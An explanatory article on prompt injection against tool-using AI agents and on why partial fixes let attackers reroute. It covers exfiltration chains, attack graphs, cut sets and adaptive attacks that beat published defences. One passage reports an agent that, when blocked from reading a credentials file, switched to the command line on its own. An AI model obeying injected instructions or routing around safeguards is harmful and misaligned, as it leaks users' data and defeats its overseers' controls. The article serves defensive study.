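# Attack rerouting after partial fixes in tool-using AI agents

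## What is an attack chain against an AI agent, and what counts as blocking part of it?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a web browser, files or a command line. An attack on an agent usually takes several steps: hostile text must reach the model, the model must act on it, the agent must obtain something valuable, and the attacker must receive it or use the agent's access to cause harm. When researchers report such an attack, the company behind the product often blocks one step. Rerouting means that an attacker then reaches the same goal through a different step, and the value of a fix depends largely on whether this happens.

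### How hostile text steers an agent

Unlike a plain chatbot, which can only return text to its user, an agent works in a loop. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of agent security, divides this loop into planning, choosing a tool, running it and updating the record of what has happened so far. The loop repeats until the agent reaches its goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue. To use a tool such as a mailbox or browser, the model writes a request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the text that the model reads before its next step. An email that the agent fetches therefore ends up in the same text as the user's instructions.

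In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this arrangement by putting instructions into content that the agent will read later. The attacker does not need to deal with the agent or its user directly. Dehghantanha calls such an attacker a "malicious content provider", who might be a web page's author, a document's owner or an outside service's operator. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV to make a recruiter's screening system approve it.

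Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with queries that force the database to always treat the visitor's text as data. Language models have no equivalent, because a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text in front of it, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Training and special markers around outside content can make a model less likely to obey injected instructions, but David C thinks it very possible that the weakness will never go away entirely, and advises designers to limit what a fooled agent can do. Injected instructions also don't have to look like commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering,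 the manipulation that fraudsters use on people.

### From one email to a data leak

In one example, an assistant can search its user's mailbox and open links. The user asks for a summary of the day's messages. One message, from a stranger, reads like a routine note from a supplier but contains an instruction for the assistant. The assistant fetches this message with the others, and the model treats the instruction as part of its task. It searches the mailbox for an older message with a confidential sales figure, then opens a link whose address contains that figure. The attacker runs the linked website, so the figure is now in the attacker's log, while the user sees an ordinary summary.

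Security researchers call the last step exfiltration, which means getting private data out of a system to the attacker. The whole sequence is an attack chain, and one complete chain from entry to goal is a route. An assistant usually has more than one route. For example, the hostile text could arrive in a calendar invitation, and the figure could leave in an outgoing email. An attack graph is a diagram of all the possible routes. The developer could filter incoming mail, train the model to ignore instructions in messages, keep older mail out of reach during a summary, or restrict links. Each of these changes is a partial fix if it blocks some steps or routes but leaves another route to the same figure open.

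*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that gives some idea of how hard the individual steps are. Participants emailed a simulated assistant to try to make it send an unauthorised message with the right recipient and content. The first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, drew about 371,000 submissions. About 362,000 reached the model, and the defences missed 180,000 of those. Only 7,200 of the undetected emails led the assistant to call its email tool. The recipient was correct in 6,100 cases, and both recipient and content were correct in 3,000, less than 1% of all submissions.

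*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) reports where attack attempts ended across both phases of the contest. Detectors caught 49.66% of attempts after the assistant had retrieved the email. Another 46.80% escaped detection but produced no tool call, so evading the detectors was usually not enough for an attack to succeed.

The steps also affect one another. Nearly 19% of the emails that the defences caught had triggered the tool, against 4% of those they missed. Wording forceful enough to trigger the tool was apparently easier to detect. The defences therefore caught more than four-fifths of the attempts that triggered the tool, though they caught only about half of all attempts. An estimate that treats the steps as independent would understate the share of tool-triggering emails that the defences catch.

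A success rate below 1% per attempt is only limited reassurance, because contestants could fail repeatedly without penalty. Teams that eventually beat a text classifier needed on average 89 submissions before their first success, and those that beat a language model acting as judge needed 506. The two target models date from 2024, so these rates may not apply to newer models, but the need to complete several steps in a row is not specific to those two.

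### The promptware kill chain

To describe longer attacks, researchers have borrowed the kill chain, a staged description of an intrusion, from older work on malware. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) uses "promptware" for prompts that make a language model application behave like malware, and its chain has seven stages.

| Stage | What happens | Can an attacker do without it? |
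|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile instructions enter the text that the model reads | No |
| Privilege escalation | The instructions get the model past its safety training or the developer's rules (jailbreaking) | Yes, if the model would perform the requested action anyway |
| Reconnaissance | The model reveals which data, tools and services are within reach | Yes, if the attacker prepared for a known product |
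| Persistence | The instructions survive in memory or stored documents and take effect again later | Yes, but command and control depends on it |
| Command and control | The agent fetches new orders from the attacker over the internet | Yes |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users, applications or devices | Yes |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, moves money, runs code or causes a physical effect | No |

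Brodt and colleagues applied this scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They report that at least 21 pass through four or more stages, though their breakdown by period adds up to 22, with none in 2023, seven in 2024 and fifteen from 2025 onwards. No case goes beyond five stages, and only two include command and control through prompts alone. The rise over time may partly reflect what researchers found interesting enough to build and publish, since the sample consists of prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers.

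Attackers may skip stages, merge them or run them at the same time. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a Lawfare essay by Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), describes an attack that began in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, Google's assistant launched Zoom and covertly streamed video of the user. The attack involved no reconnaissance and no command and control, so a defence against either stage would not have affected it. The number of stages is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is. The mail assistant above leaks its figure in two stages, or three if the model needs jailbreaking first.

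### The lethal trifecta

The kill chain is rather coarse for data theft, since finding the confidential figure and sending it out both fall within the final stage. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", separates them in a simpler scheme in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He lists three capabilities that together expose an agent to theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The mail assistant has all three, since its mailbox contains both private data and untrusted content, and its links provide a way to send data out.

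This kind of theft fails if a developer completely removes any one of the three capabilities. The third is hard to remove completely because data can leave through a request to another service, an image that loads from a website, or a link for the user to click. Disabling one of these narrows the capability without removing it. Willison observed that vendors had promptly fixed almost all the reported attacks on their products, usually by locking down the route data could take out. The model in such a product can still read hostile text and act on it. The scheme also covers only theft, because an attacker who wants an agent to delete files doesn't need to send data anywhere.

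OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an optional setting in ChatGPT, is a broad fix of this type. It limits web browsing to cached pages, disables agent mode and restricts other outbound connections to prevent the final stage of exfiltration. Injected instructions can still arrive in a cached page or an uploaded file and distort an answer. OpenAI says data could also still escape through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. The fix is therefore partial, though it blocks far more routes than a patch for a single reported link.

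Anthropic has focused more on stopping the agent from carrying out harmful actions. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which software checks proposed actions so that the user does not have to approve each one. Willison's archive of notes, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a test of this mode that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in 2026. The testers made 720 attempts against three recent Claude models, using 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None succeeded, a much lower success rate than in the 2025 contest results. Willison would still like more independent confirmation, and he doubts that any such check could catch a malicious software package that a project appears to need for its ordinary tests.

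### Variants and rerouting

Suppose the developer of the mail assistant installs a filter that recognises the attacker's email. The attacker rewrites the message, the filter misses it, and the rest of the attack proceeds as before. The rewritten message is a variant, which is the same step in a different form. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026), who works for the security company Preamble, explains why variants are so easy to produce. He distinguishes the attacker's intent from the wording that conveys it and from the action that the product finally takes. Many wordings can lead to one action, so he recommends labelling attacks by intent. David C likewise notes that an attacker has infinitely many ways to rephrase a message when a filter looks for known bad phrases.

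Suppose the developer disables links instead. The attacker then sends a new message that gets the assistant to put the confidential figure in an outgoing email. This is rerouting, because the block on links still works but the assistant sends the figure out by another route.

The two responses call for different remedies. A better filter can catch more variants, even if it never catches all of them. Improving the block on links would not help against the outgoing email, because the attack no longer passes through that block. A test that only checks whether the assistant opens forbidden links would also give the block a perfect score, even though the attack can still succeed by email.

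A variant and a reroute are sometimes hard to distinguish. Suppose a developer permits links only to a few trusted websites, and an attacker finds that one of those sites will store the stolen data. The attack uses the same tool with a new destination, so it could be called either a variant or a reroute, depending on how finely one divides the steps. Either way, the user is still at risk because the fix left a complete route open.

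### Who finds the other way

Often a person finds the new route by studying the fix. Anthropic restricts the addresses that Claude's web-fetching tool may open, to stop injected instructions from making the model compose an address containing private data. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul found a gap in this rule. The tool also accepted links from pages it had already fetched, and Paul used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from opening those links.

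An automated search can do similar work at a larger scale. A program generates candidate attacks, tries them against the defence and uses the results to produce better ones. This is an adaptive attack because it changes in response to the defence. Attacks written by a model are not necessarily adaptive. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new prompts based on techniques from their contest, of which 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. They did not have the model revise the prompts that failed, so the results show that the techniques are reusable but not how well an adaptive search would perform.

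The hijacked agent may also find an alternative during its task. In November 2025, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, in which a poisoned web page directed the agent to retrieve a file of credentials. Antigravity's file-reading tools blocked access to the file. According to Willison, the model's reasoning log shows the failed attempts and then a decision to try the command line, where the model expected the restriction not to apply. The attacker had asked for the credentials, but the model switched tools on its own. In such a case, the attacker does not need to know that a block exists, and the developer has no time to notice the failed attempts before the agent tries another route.

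## How can a defender tell whether another route remains?

The standard way for a developer to find remaining routes before an attacker does is to draw the attack graph, delete the steps that a fix blocks, and check whether a path still leads from the attacker's starting point to the goal. Security researchers developed this method for computer networks from the late 1990s onwards, and several groups have recently applied it to AI agents. The check is quick, but its result is only as reliable as the graph, and a complete graph is hard to draw for an agent.

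### Attack graphs for computer networks

Vulnerability scanners in the 1990s listed the weaknesses on each machine but gave little indication of how an attacker might combine them. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998) proposed representing attacks as a graph. Each node is a state of the attack, such as "the attacker has an ordinary user's access to this machine". Each edge is a single action that moves the attack from one state to another, and a route is any path from the start to the goal. Either the attacker or an unwitting helper may perform the action, so a hijacked AI agent fits the model in the same way as an employee who runs a disguised program.

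The proposed software would build the graph from a library of attack steps, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and equipment. It joins steps whose conditions match, so it can find attacks that combine known steps in ways nobody has yet carried out. Each edge has a weight, which may be the chance of success, the time or the effort. Because these weights are rough estimates, Phillips and Swiler looked for all routes that come close to the best one.

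Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002), in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, generated attack graphs with a model checker, a program that explores every state a formal description of a system can reach. They modified it to return every way of violating a given claim, for example that an intruder never gains full control of the database machine. Their first network had two target machines and four types of attack step. After they added two machines, four more types of step and some further vulnerabilities, the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges.

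The smaller network contains an early example of rerouting. One of the four steps exploited a flaw in a remote-login service, and one version of that step escaped the network's alarm system. With the step removed, the intruder could still take over the database machine, but only by setting off the alarm, so the fix was useful even though it left a route open. Removing any one of the other three steps would have stopped the intruder.

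### Six routes through a mail assistant

The mail assistant from the previous section is a small example, here with invented numbers. Suppose hostile text can enter through an email or a calendar invitation. In both cases, the model must then follow the hostile text for the attack to work. The confidential figure can leave through a link, an outgoing email or a shared document. Two entry points, one shared step and three exits give 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 routes. If the developer disables links, four routes remain.

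A cut set is a set of steps whose removal closes every route. It is minimal if restoring any one of its steps would reopen a route. The assistant has three minimal cut sets:

- the model's decision to obey;
- both entries;
- all three exits.

Blocking some of the ways in and some of the ways out does not stop the attack. If the developer blocks hostile email, links and outgoing email, an attacker can still send an invitation and collect the figure from a shared document.

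The number of closed routes is a poor measure of how much safer the assistant has become. Suppose that, once the model obeys the attacker, an attack succeeds with probability 0.6 through a link, 0.5 through outgoing email and 0.1 through a shared document. An attacker who picks a route at random succeeds with probability 0.4. Disabling links halves this to 0.2 if the attacker still picks at random among all three. For an attacker who uses the best available route, the probability falls only from 0.6 to 0.5. If the attacker can try every route and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works falls from 0.82 to 0.55. A test that spread its attempts evenly over the routes would therefore show a much larger improvement than the defender would get against a well-informed attacker. Blocking the shared document instead would slightly lower the average and make no difference to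 an attacker who uses the best route.

Jha and colleagues modeled this sort of attacker. Where they had no data on what would happen next, they assumed that the intruder would make the choice most likely to succeed. With made-up probabilities, the intruder in their small network had a 0.2 chance of reaching the database machine undetected. The intruder's best plan was to seize one of the two target machines and attack the other from there, over an unmonitored connection. Adding a monitor on that connection cut the chance to 0.025, while adding one on the database machine cut it only to 0.16.

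### Finding the smallest set of fixes

Testing whether a proposed set of fixes is sufficient takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Finding the smallest sufficient set is much harder. Jha and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, which is to find the smallest group of elements that includes at least one member of every set in a collection.

Each route uses a set of attack steps, and a defender closes the route by removing at least one of them. A sufficient group of fixes must therefore "hit" every route, as in the hitting set problem. Any hitting set problem can also be redrawn as an attack graph, so a fast general method for attack graphs would solve every hitting set problem too. No known method does this in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Part of the difficulty is that one type of step can appear on many edges.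 If a defender could cut each edge separately, with its own level of effort, standard algorithms would quickly find the cut that takes the least total effort.

Jha and colleagues suggest a greedy algorithm as a practical substitute. It removes the step that appears in the most open routes and repeats this until no route is left. If no step appears in more than *d* routes, counting routes that use the same set of steps as one, the set it removes is at most H(*d*) times the smallest possible size, where H(*d*) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*d*. This factor is 2.45 when *d* is 6 and about 7.5 when *d* is 1,000. In the mail assistant, the model's decision lies on all six routes, so the algorithm removes only that step, which is the smallest possible set.

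No setting switches that decision off. The attacker carries out each attack step, and a defender can prevent it only by changing the conditions it needs. *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening Via Exploit Dependency Graphs* (Noel, Jajodia and colleagues, 2003) makes this point about networks. Some of a step's conditions result from earlier steps, so an administrator can't control them directly. The administrator does control the initial conditions, which hold before the attack begins, such as which services are running and who has access to a file.

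Noel and colleagues wrote the attacker's goal as a logical formula over the initial conditions, worked out which combinations of changes make the formula false, and chose the cheapest combination. Minimizing over individual exploits can miss that combination, because two exploits may depend on the same condition, and because blocking an exploit may require an expensive change when a cheaper one elsewhere would work.

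In the mail assistant, suppose that disabling links causes two units of inconvenience, disabling outgoing email causes three, and disabling shared documents causes two. Refusing all mail and invitations from strangers causes nine. Another setting closes all three exits by taking the assistant offline while it reads messages, and causes four. Although the three exits form the largest of the minimal cut sets when counted in attack steps, the developer can close them with that one setting and with less inconvenience than closing any other minimal cut set.

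### Generating attack graphs for agents

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts MulVAL, an established attack-graph generator, to applications in which several agents pass work to one another. The analyst lists facts about the application, including which agent receives the user's request, which agents exchange data, which language model each agent uses and which safeguards are missing. Rules then combine these facts into attack steps. For example, an agent is open to prompt injection if it takes input, runs on a model with a relevant known weakness, and does not clean its input.

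Because no standard catalogue of such weaknesses existed, Gandhi and colleagues started one. It had 44 records from three papers and their own experiments, covering 37 versions of language models. ATAG uses the recorded success rates to rank routes by risk. It multiplies the scores of the conditions a step needs, and when several steps lead to the same intermediate goal, it keeps the highest score.

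Gandhi and colleagues tested ATAG on a trip planner and an automatic email responder, both running on GPT-4o-mini. The generated graphs contained every attack they had demonstrated on the two applications. This is a weak test, because they had written the rules to describe those same attacks. It shows that the notation can express an attack on several agents, but not that ATAG would find a route nobody had thought of.

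The trip planner shows how an attack graph can omit a route that is still open. One agent extracts the destination from the user's request, another researches it on the web, and a third writes the itinerary. Under the rules for this application, the attack must begin with hostile text in the request, so cleaning the first agent's input makes the attacker's goal unreachable on the graph. In practice, the research agent could still come across a hostile page during an ordinary web search. The graph includes that route only if an analyst thinks to add a rule for it. The rules also treat input cleaning as either present or absent, although filters miss some variants of hostile text. Gandhi and colleagues leave larger applications and the automatic choice of fixes to future work.

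### Three routes to a mass failure

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) applies cut sets to the danger that a hidden rule lies dormant in many agents and later makes them destroy data together. For this to happen, six conditions must all hold. The rule must be present, survive until it is needed, and meet something that triggers it. The agent must have the authority to act and a valuable target within its reach. Detection and recovery must also fail to contain the damage.

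The attack must also reach a large number of agents, and Matsuoka distinguishes three routes:

- **Compromised release:** a widely used model or add-on already contains the rule, and a later broadcast, such as a mass email, triggers it.
- **Later seeding:** clean agents pick up the rule after release, for instance from shared memory, and a broadcast triggers it.
- **Peer spread:** an infected agent passes the rule or the trigger on to other agents, so the attacker needs no broadcast.

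Removing any one of the six shared conditions closes all three routes. A defender who cannot guarantee that can instead block everything in one of two other minimal cut sets: trigger broadcasts and peer spread, or compromised releases, later seeding and peer spread. Inspecting every new release, however thoroughly, closes only one route. Blocking trigger broadcasts closes two but leaves peer spread open.

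Matsuoka considers some of the six shared conditions more enforceable than others, although all six look equally good in theory. To remove the hidden rule, its persistence or its trigger, a defender has to judge the content or origin of text and models, and these checks may be incomplete. Software outside the model can deny an action, protect a target or keep backups beyond the agent's reach without judging any text. A list of permissions that the model interprets does not provide this protection.

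Matsuoka then compared four types of system.

| System | Assumed controls | Routes still open | Worst remaining outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-only model on a local machine | No tools, credentials or network access | None that reaches a target | Misleading text, or a leak that the user passes on |
| Isolated agent with tools | Disposable workspace, no contact with other agents, recoverable snapshot | Local activation only | Damage inside the workspace until recovery |
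| Networked agents with shared memory | None of the above; broad tools and common credentials | All three | Destruction and reinfection across the whole group |
| Hardened network | Signed releases, controlled memory writes, filtered messages, minimal permissions, unalterable backups | None; controls cut each route at two or more points | A failure that stays local |

Matsuoka derived these results from assumed controls and did not attack any of the four systems. He found no public incident up to 5 August 2026 that passes through the whole graph, although researchers have demonstrated its components separately. He warns that these demonstrations do not prove the full chain works, because a step's success rate in one experiment may not hold within a longer attack.

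A defender who checks each group of agents separately can also miss peer spread. In Matsuoka's invented example, an infected agent of a networked type infects on average 0.75 others of its own type and 0.40 of a more isolated type. An infected agent of the isolated type infects on average 0.45 others of its own type and 0.55 of the networked type. The infection would die out within either type alone, because each case produces fewer than one new case of the same type. Together the two types sustain it, with an overall growth factor of 1.092. Cutting the link between them in either direction would lower the factor to 0.75 and stop the spread.

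### Computing a cut while the system runs

The right place to cut a route can change within seconds. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Airlock* on a smart-home service in which one agent distributes a schedule and an assistant uses it to answer questions and control a lamp. They put an error into the schedule. When the system rejected the schedule before the assistant read it, no faulty lamp commands followed. When the alarm came fifteen seconds after the assistant began serving users, thirteen faulty commands went through even though the system rejected the schedule, as many as with no intervention, because the error was already in the assistant's memory.

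Airlock records which agent has read what, and uses this to compute the minimum cut between the affected agents and the actions that need protection. It considers only switches that can act in time. In the late case, it withdrew the assistant's permission to control devices, which stopped all the faulty lamp commands while an unrelated agent kept working. Blocking every device command would also have protected the lamp, but it would have stopped the unrelated agent.

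The assistant still gave about 33 faulty answers per run because Zhan and colleagues chose not to protect its replies. A cut closes only the routes to goals that someone has marked on the graph. Airlock also relies on an alarm correctly identifying the original fault, and on that fault not adapting to avoid the controls. An attacker who plans a reroute would violate the second assumption.

### Choosing controls on a budget

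Most developers cannot afford every control, so they need a way to choose among them. *Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026) compares several methods for choosing controls on seven attack graphs at different budgets, 27 cases in all. The graphs describe threats such as ransomware and intrusions into industrial plants, and none involves AI agents. The paper measures risk as the attacker's chance of success on the best remaining route, the same measure that fell from 0.6 to 0.5 in the mail assistant.

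An optimisation program achieved the lowest risk throughout, as expected, because it directly minimises this measure. Two simpler rules were less consistent. One chose the most effective controls but ignored where they sat in the graph, which can leave a whole route unprotected. The other chose the controls that applied to the most steps but ignored how well they worked. Four language models, given the graph and rough effectiveness ratings, came close to the optimum on the four smaller graphs but did worse on the larger ones.

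The language models were less dependable as judges of a finished selection. On the smallest graph, their grades agreed well with the computed risk (a correlation of −0.87, where −1 is perfect agreement), but on the largest the correlation was only −0.27. Relabelling a poor selection as "optimal" greatly improved its grade. The judges included ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the newer models that have since replaced them may do better. Still, a developer who has the graph can use a short program to determine exactly whether a route remains, so there is little reason to ask a language model.

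Computing power is seldom the obstacle either. Although the problem is hard in theory, the optimisation method typically solves graphs of 20,000 nodes in under four minutes. The inputs are a larger source of uncertainty. Malacaria and Zhang point out that nobody can observe a control's true effectiveness, so their solution is optimal only within the model. One of their graphs has a single route, which makes rerouting impossible, while the largest has 44.

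### What the graph leaves out

Jha and colleagues proved that their graphs contain every attack that is possible in the model, but a step that the analyst left out of the model cannot appear in any route. In the Antigravity attack, for example, a graph that showed only the file-reading tools as a way to the credentials, and not the command line, would have shown the route as closed. A general-purpose tool such as a command line or a browser adds a very large number of edges to the graph, and few analysts will draw them all.

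Published research helps analysts more with some of the missing parts than with others. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers into 28 categories by the part of the system attacked and how long the attack takes to unfold. Seven categories had no published defence, and three of these had documented attacks. The real gap could be smaller, because commercial products may have defences that the survey does not cover.

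In a conventional network, a flaw is usually either present or patched, so a fix can fairly be described as removing an edge. A language model, however, may obey a hostile message once and ignore it the next time. A filter that stops 90% of hostile messages weakens the edge but doesn't remove it. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends twenty messages has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. A set of such filters is therefore not strictly a cut set, even if the diagram shows every route as closed.

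Replacing the edges with probabilities helps only if the defender combines them correctly. Malacaria and Zhang multiply the probabilities along a route, which assumes that the steps are independent, but the steps in the LLMail-Inject contest were not.

Defenders cannot always list every attack chain in advance. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) studies agents that keep files and memories between sessions. In the chains it examines, hostile text enters a stored file, the agent later reads it, and the model then takes a high-risk action, such as running a command or messaging another agent. Zha and Wang describe the ideal defence as a hitting set that breaks every such chain with the least loss of usefulness. But they say the number of chains may be infinite, in which case a designer could not fully specify the problem or solve it.

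Their alternative is to choose one cutting point for each class of content, whatever the text says:

- **Fixed configuration files:** the agent cannot write to them at all.
- **Ordinary working files:** the agent may write to them, but cannot read suspect text back while it is able to take high-risk actions.
- **Long-term memory:** new entries wait in a separate store until they pass checks on their format, source and scope.
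- **Emails, web pages and other outside content:** the agent may read and summarise them, but afterwards needs approval for high-risk actions or loses the ability to take them.

This approach replaces a search through all possible messages with a far smaller search through the agent's tools and storage. Zha and Wang's guarantee still depends on several assumptions. Software outside the model must control every high-risk action and decide when stored text enters the model. The labels that mark content as suspect must persist between sessions, and the model must be unable to remove them. The system must also start from files verified as clean. A single tool that bypasses the controlling software would break the guarantee, so the developer still has to look for missing edges, but can check the tools one by one.

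## How do published prompt injection defences fare when the attacker adapts?

Most published defences against prompt injection fail against an attacker who can revise the hostile text and try again. Several defences that stopped at least 95% of a standard set of attacks stopped fewer than 30% once researchers searched for new wording, and some stopped almost none. The most resistant model in a November 2026 test took much longer to break, but a long search still succeeded in about a third of scenarios. Nearly all of this research tests only whether the agent obeys the hostile text, so it is better evidence about variants of an attack than about rerouting.

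### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks that the tester chose before examining the defence. Many researchers take theirs from AgentDojo, a test environment in which an agent handles simulated email, bank accounts, travel bookings and team chat. AgentDojo pairs an ordinary user request with an attacker's goal, such as sending an unauthorised email, and checks whether the agent carried out that goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports more than 900 such pairs. The standard attack is a template with the same wording for every defence.

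A test can be static even if a computer optimised the attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a test in which researchers optimised hostile text against an unprotected model, then tried the same text on the protected one. In an adaptive attack, they would have optimised the text against the protected model.

A defence can have a near-zero attack success rate on a static test because it has learned to recognise particular wording. Developers often train detectors and models on known attacks, and the test set may contain similar ones. The undefended model may also already ignore the known wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would get a near-perfect score on this test.

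Researchers in image recognition had the same problem years earlier. According to Ma and colleagues, many defences that had done well against fixed attacks failed once attackers adapted. A later study broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tested them against adaptive attacks, so passing an adaptive test doesn't guarantee that a defence is robust if the attack used was too weak.

### Twelve defences under attack

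The most extensive test of this kind is by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which later appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked twelve defences of four kinds:

- Prompting defences change the text around the untrusted content. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, and RPO adds a prompt that a computer has optimised to prevent harmful answers.
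- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) teach the model to resist by training it on examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) use a separate model to flag suspicious text.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads the suspect text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent proposes the same tool calls.

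RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaking, where the attacker is the user. The other ten defences address prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues tested eight of these on agents, using 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

The researchers assumed an attacker who knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. Depending on the test, the attacker could see the model's internal calculations, the probabilities of its outputs, or only the outputs themselves. Every attack repeated a loop of proposing hostile text, scoring the result, and keeping and revising the best candidates. Three kinds of attack were automated, and people carried out the fourth. Of the automated kinds, gradient-based methods use the model's internal calculations to choose changes, reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by trial and error, and search has a language model rewrite promising candidates. For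 each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work. Against agents, they used search, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

The static attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but search raised the rate to about 95% or more. For MetaSecAlign, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Search succeeded about 90% of the time or more against three of the filters and 71% of the time against PIGuard. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded in 76% of scenarios, and one who knew exactly how it worked succeeded in 95%.

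Reinforcement learning attacks beat StruQ and Circuit Breakers in 100% of cases and RPO in 98%. Against Data Sentinel, they redirected the model to a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

These headline figures hide large differences between models. The table gives attack success rates for two of the four models in the agent tests.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: static attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
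|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, but the search attack succeeded against the same undefended model in three-quarters of scenarios. A static test on this model would therefore give every defence in the table a perfect score, whether or not the defence helped.

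Some defences also did better in the search on GPT-5 Mini than the paper's summary suggests. Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues conclude in the summary that prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. They note that their search varies a lot from run to run, and they expect a larger budget to close the gap. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made almost no difference.

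Some of the protection made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of them without a defence but only 39% with PIGuard, the filter that did best against search-based attacks.

### People against machines

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge fixed the user's request and the attacker's goal, and contestants wrote the hostile text. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which most real attackers cannot do, but they did not know whether a defence was present. Contestants beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

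The researchers could compare people with automated search in 29 scenarios. Search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The comparison favours the people, since many of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Three contestants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The share of individual attempts that succeeded was far lower. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of attempts succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. MELON made each attempt much less likely to work, but a crowd of people still eventually succeeded. In some other challenges, contestants succeeded more often with the defence than without it. Skill and effort varied widely among contestants, so this doesn't show that the defence backfired.

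*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest with a similar result, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

Automated attackers may now be stronger than human ones. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models while training those models to resist. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, report that it found working attacks in more scenarios from the later contest than human testers did. It also beat all of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 models, up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6, which the researchers call their most robust model so far, but they say robustness "remains far from solved".

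### Two other tests of published defences

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar pattern seven months before Nasr and colleagues. The tests covered eight defences, including detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing of outside content and extra training. The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and the attacker had full access to the models and the defences.

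Without a defence, ordinary attacks succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. The best defence lowered the Vicuna figure to 12%. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence on both agents. For the Llama agent, that is far above the 9% rate for ordinary attacks with no defence. A trained detector caught 61% of the original attacks on the Vicuna agent but only 1% of the adapted ones.

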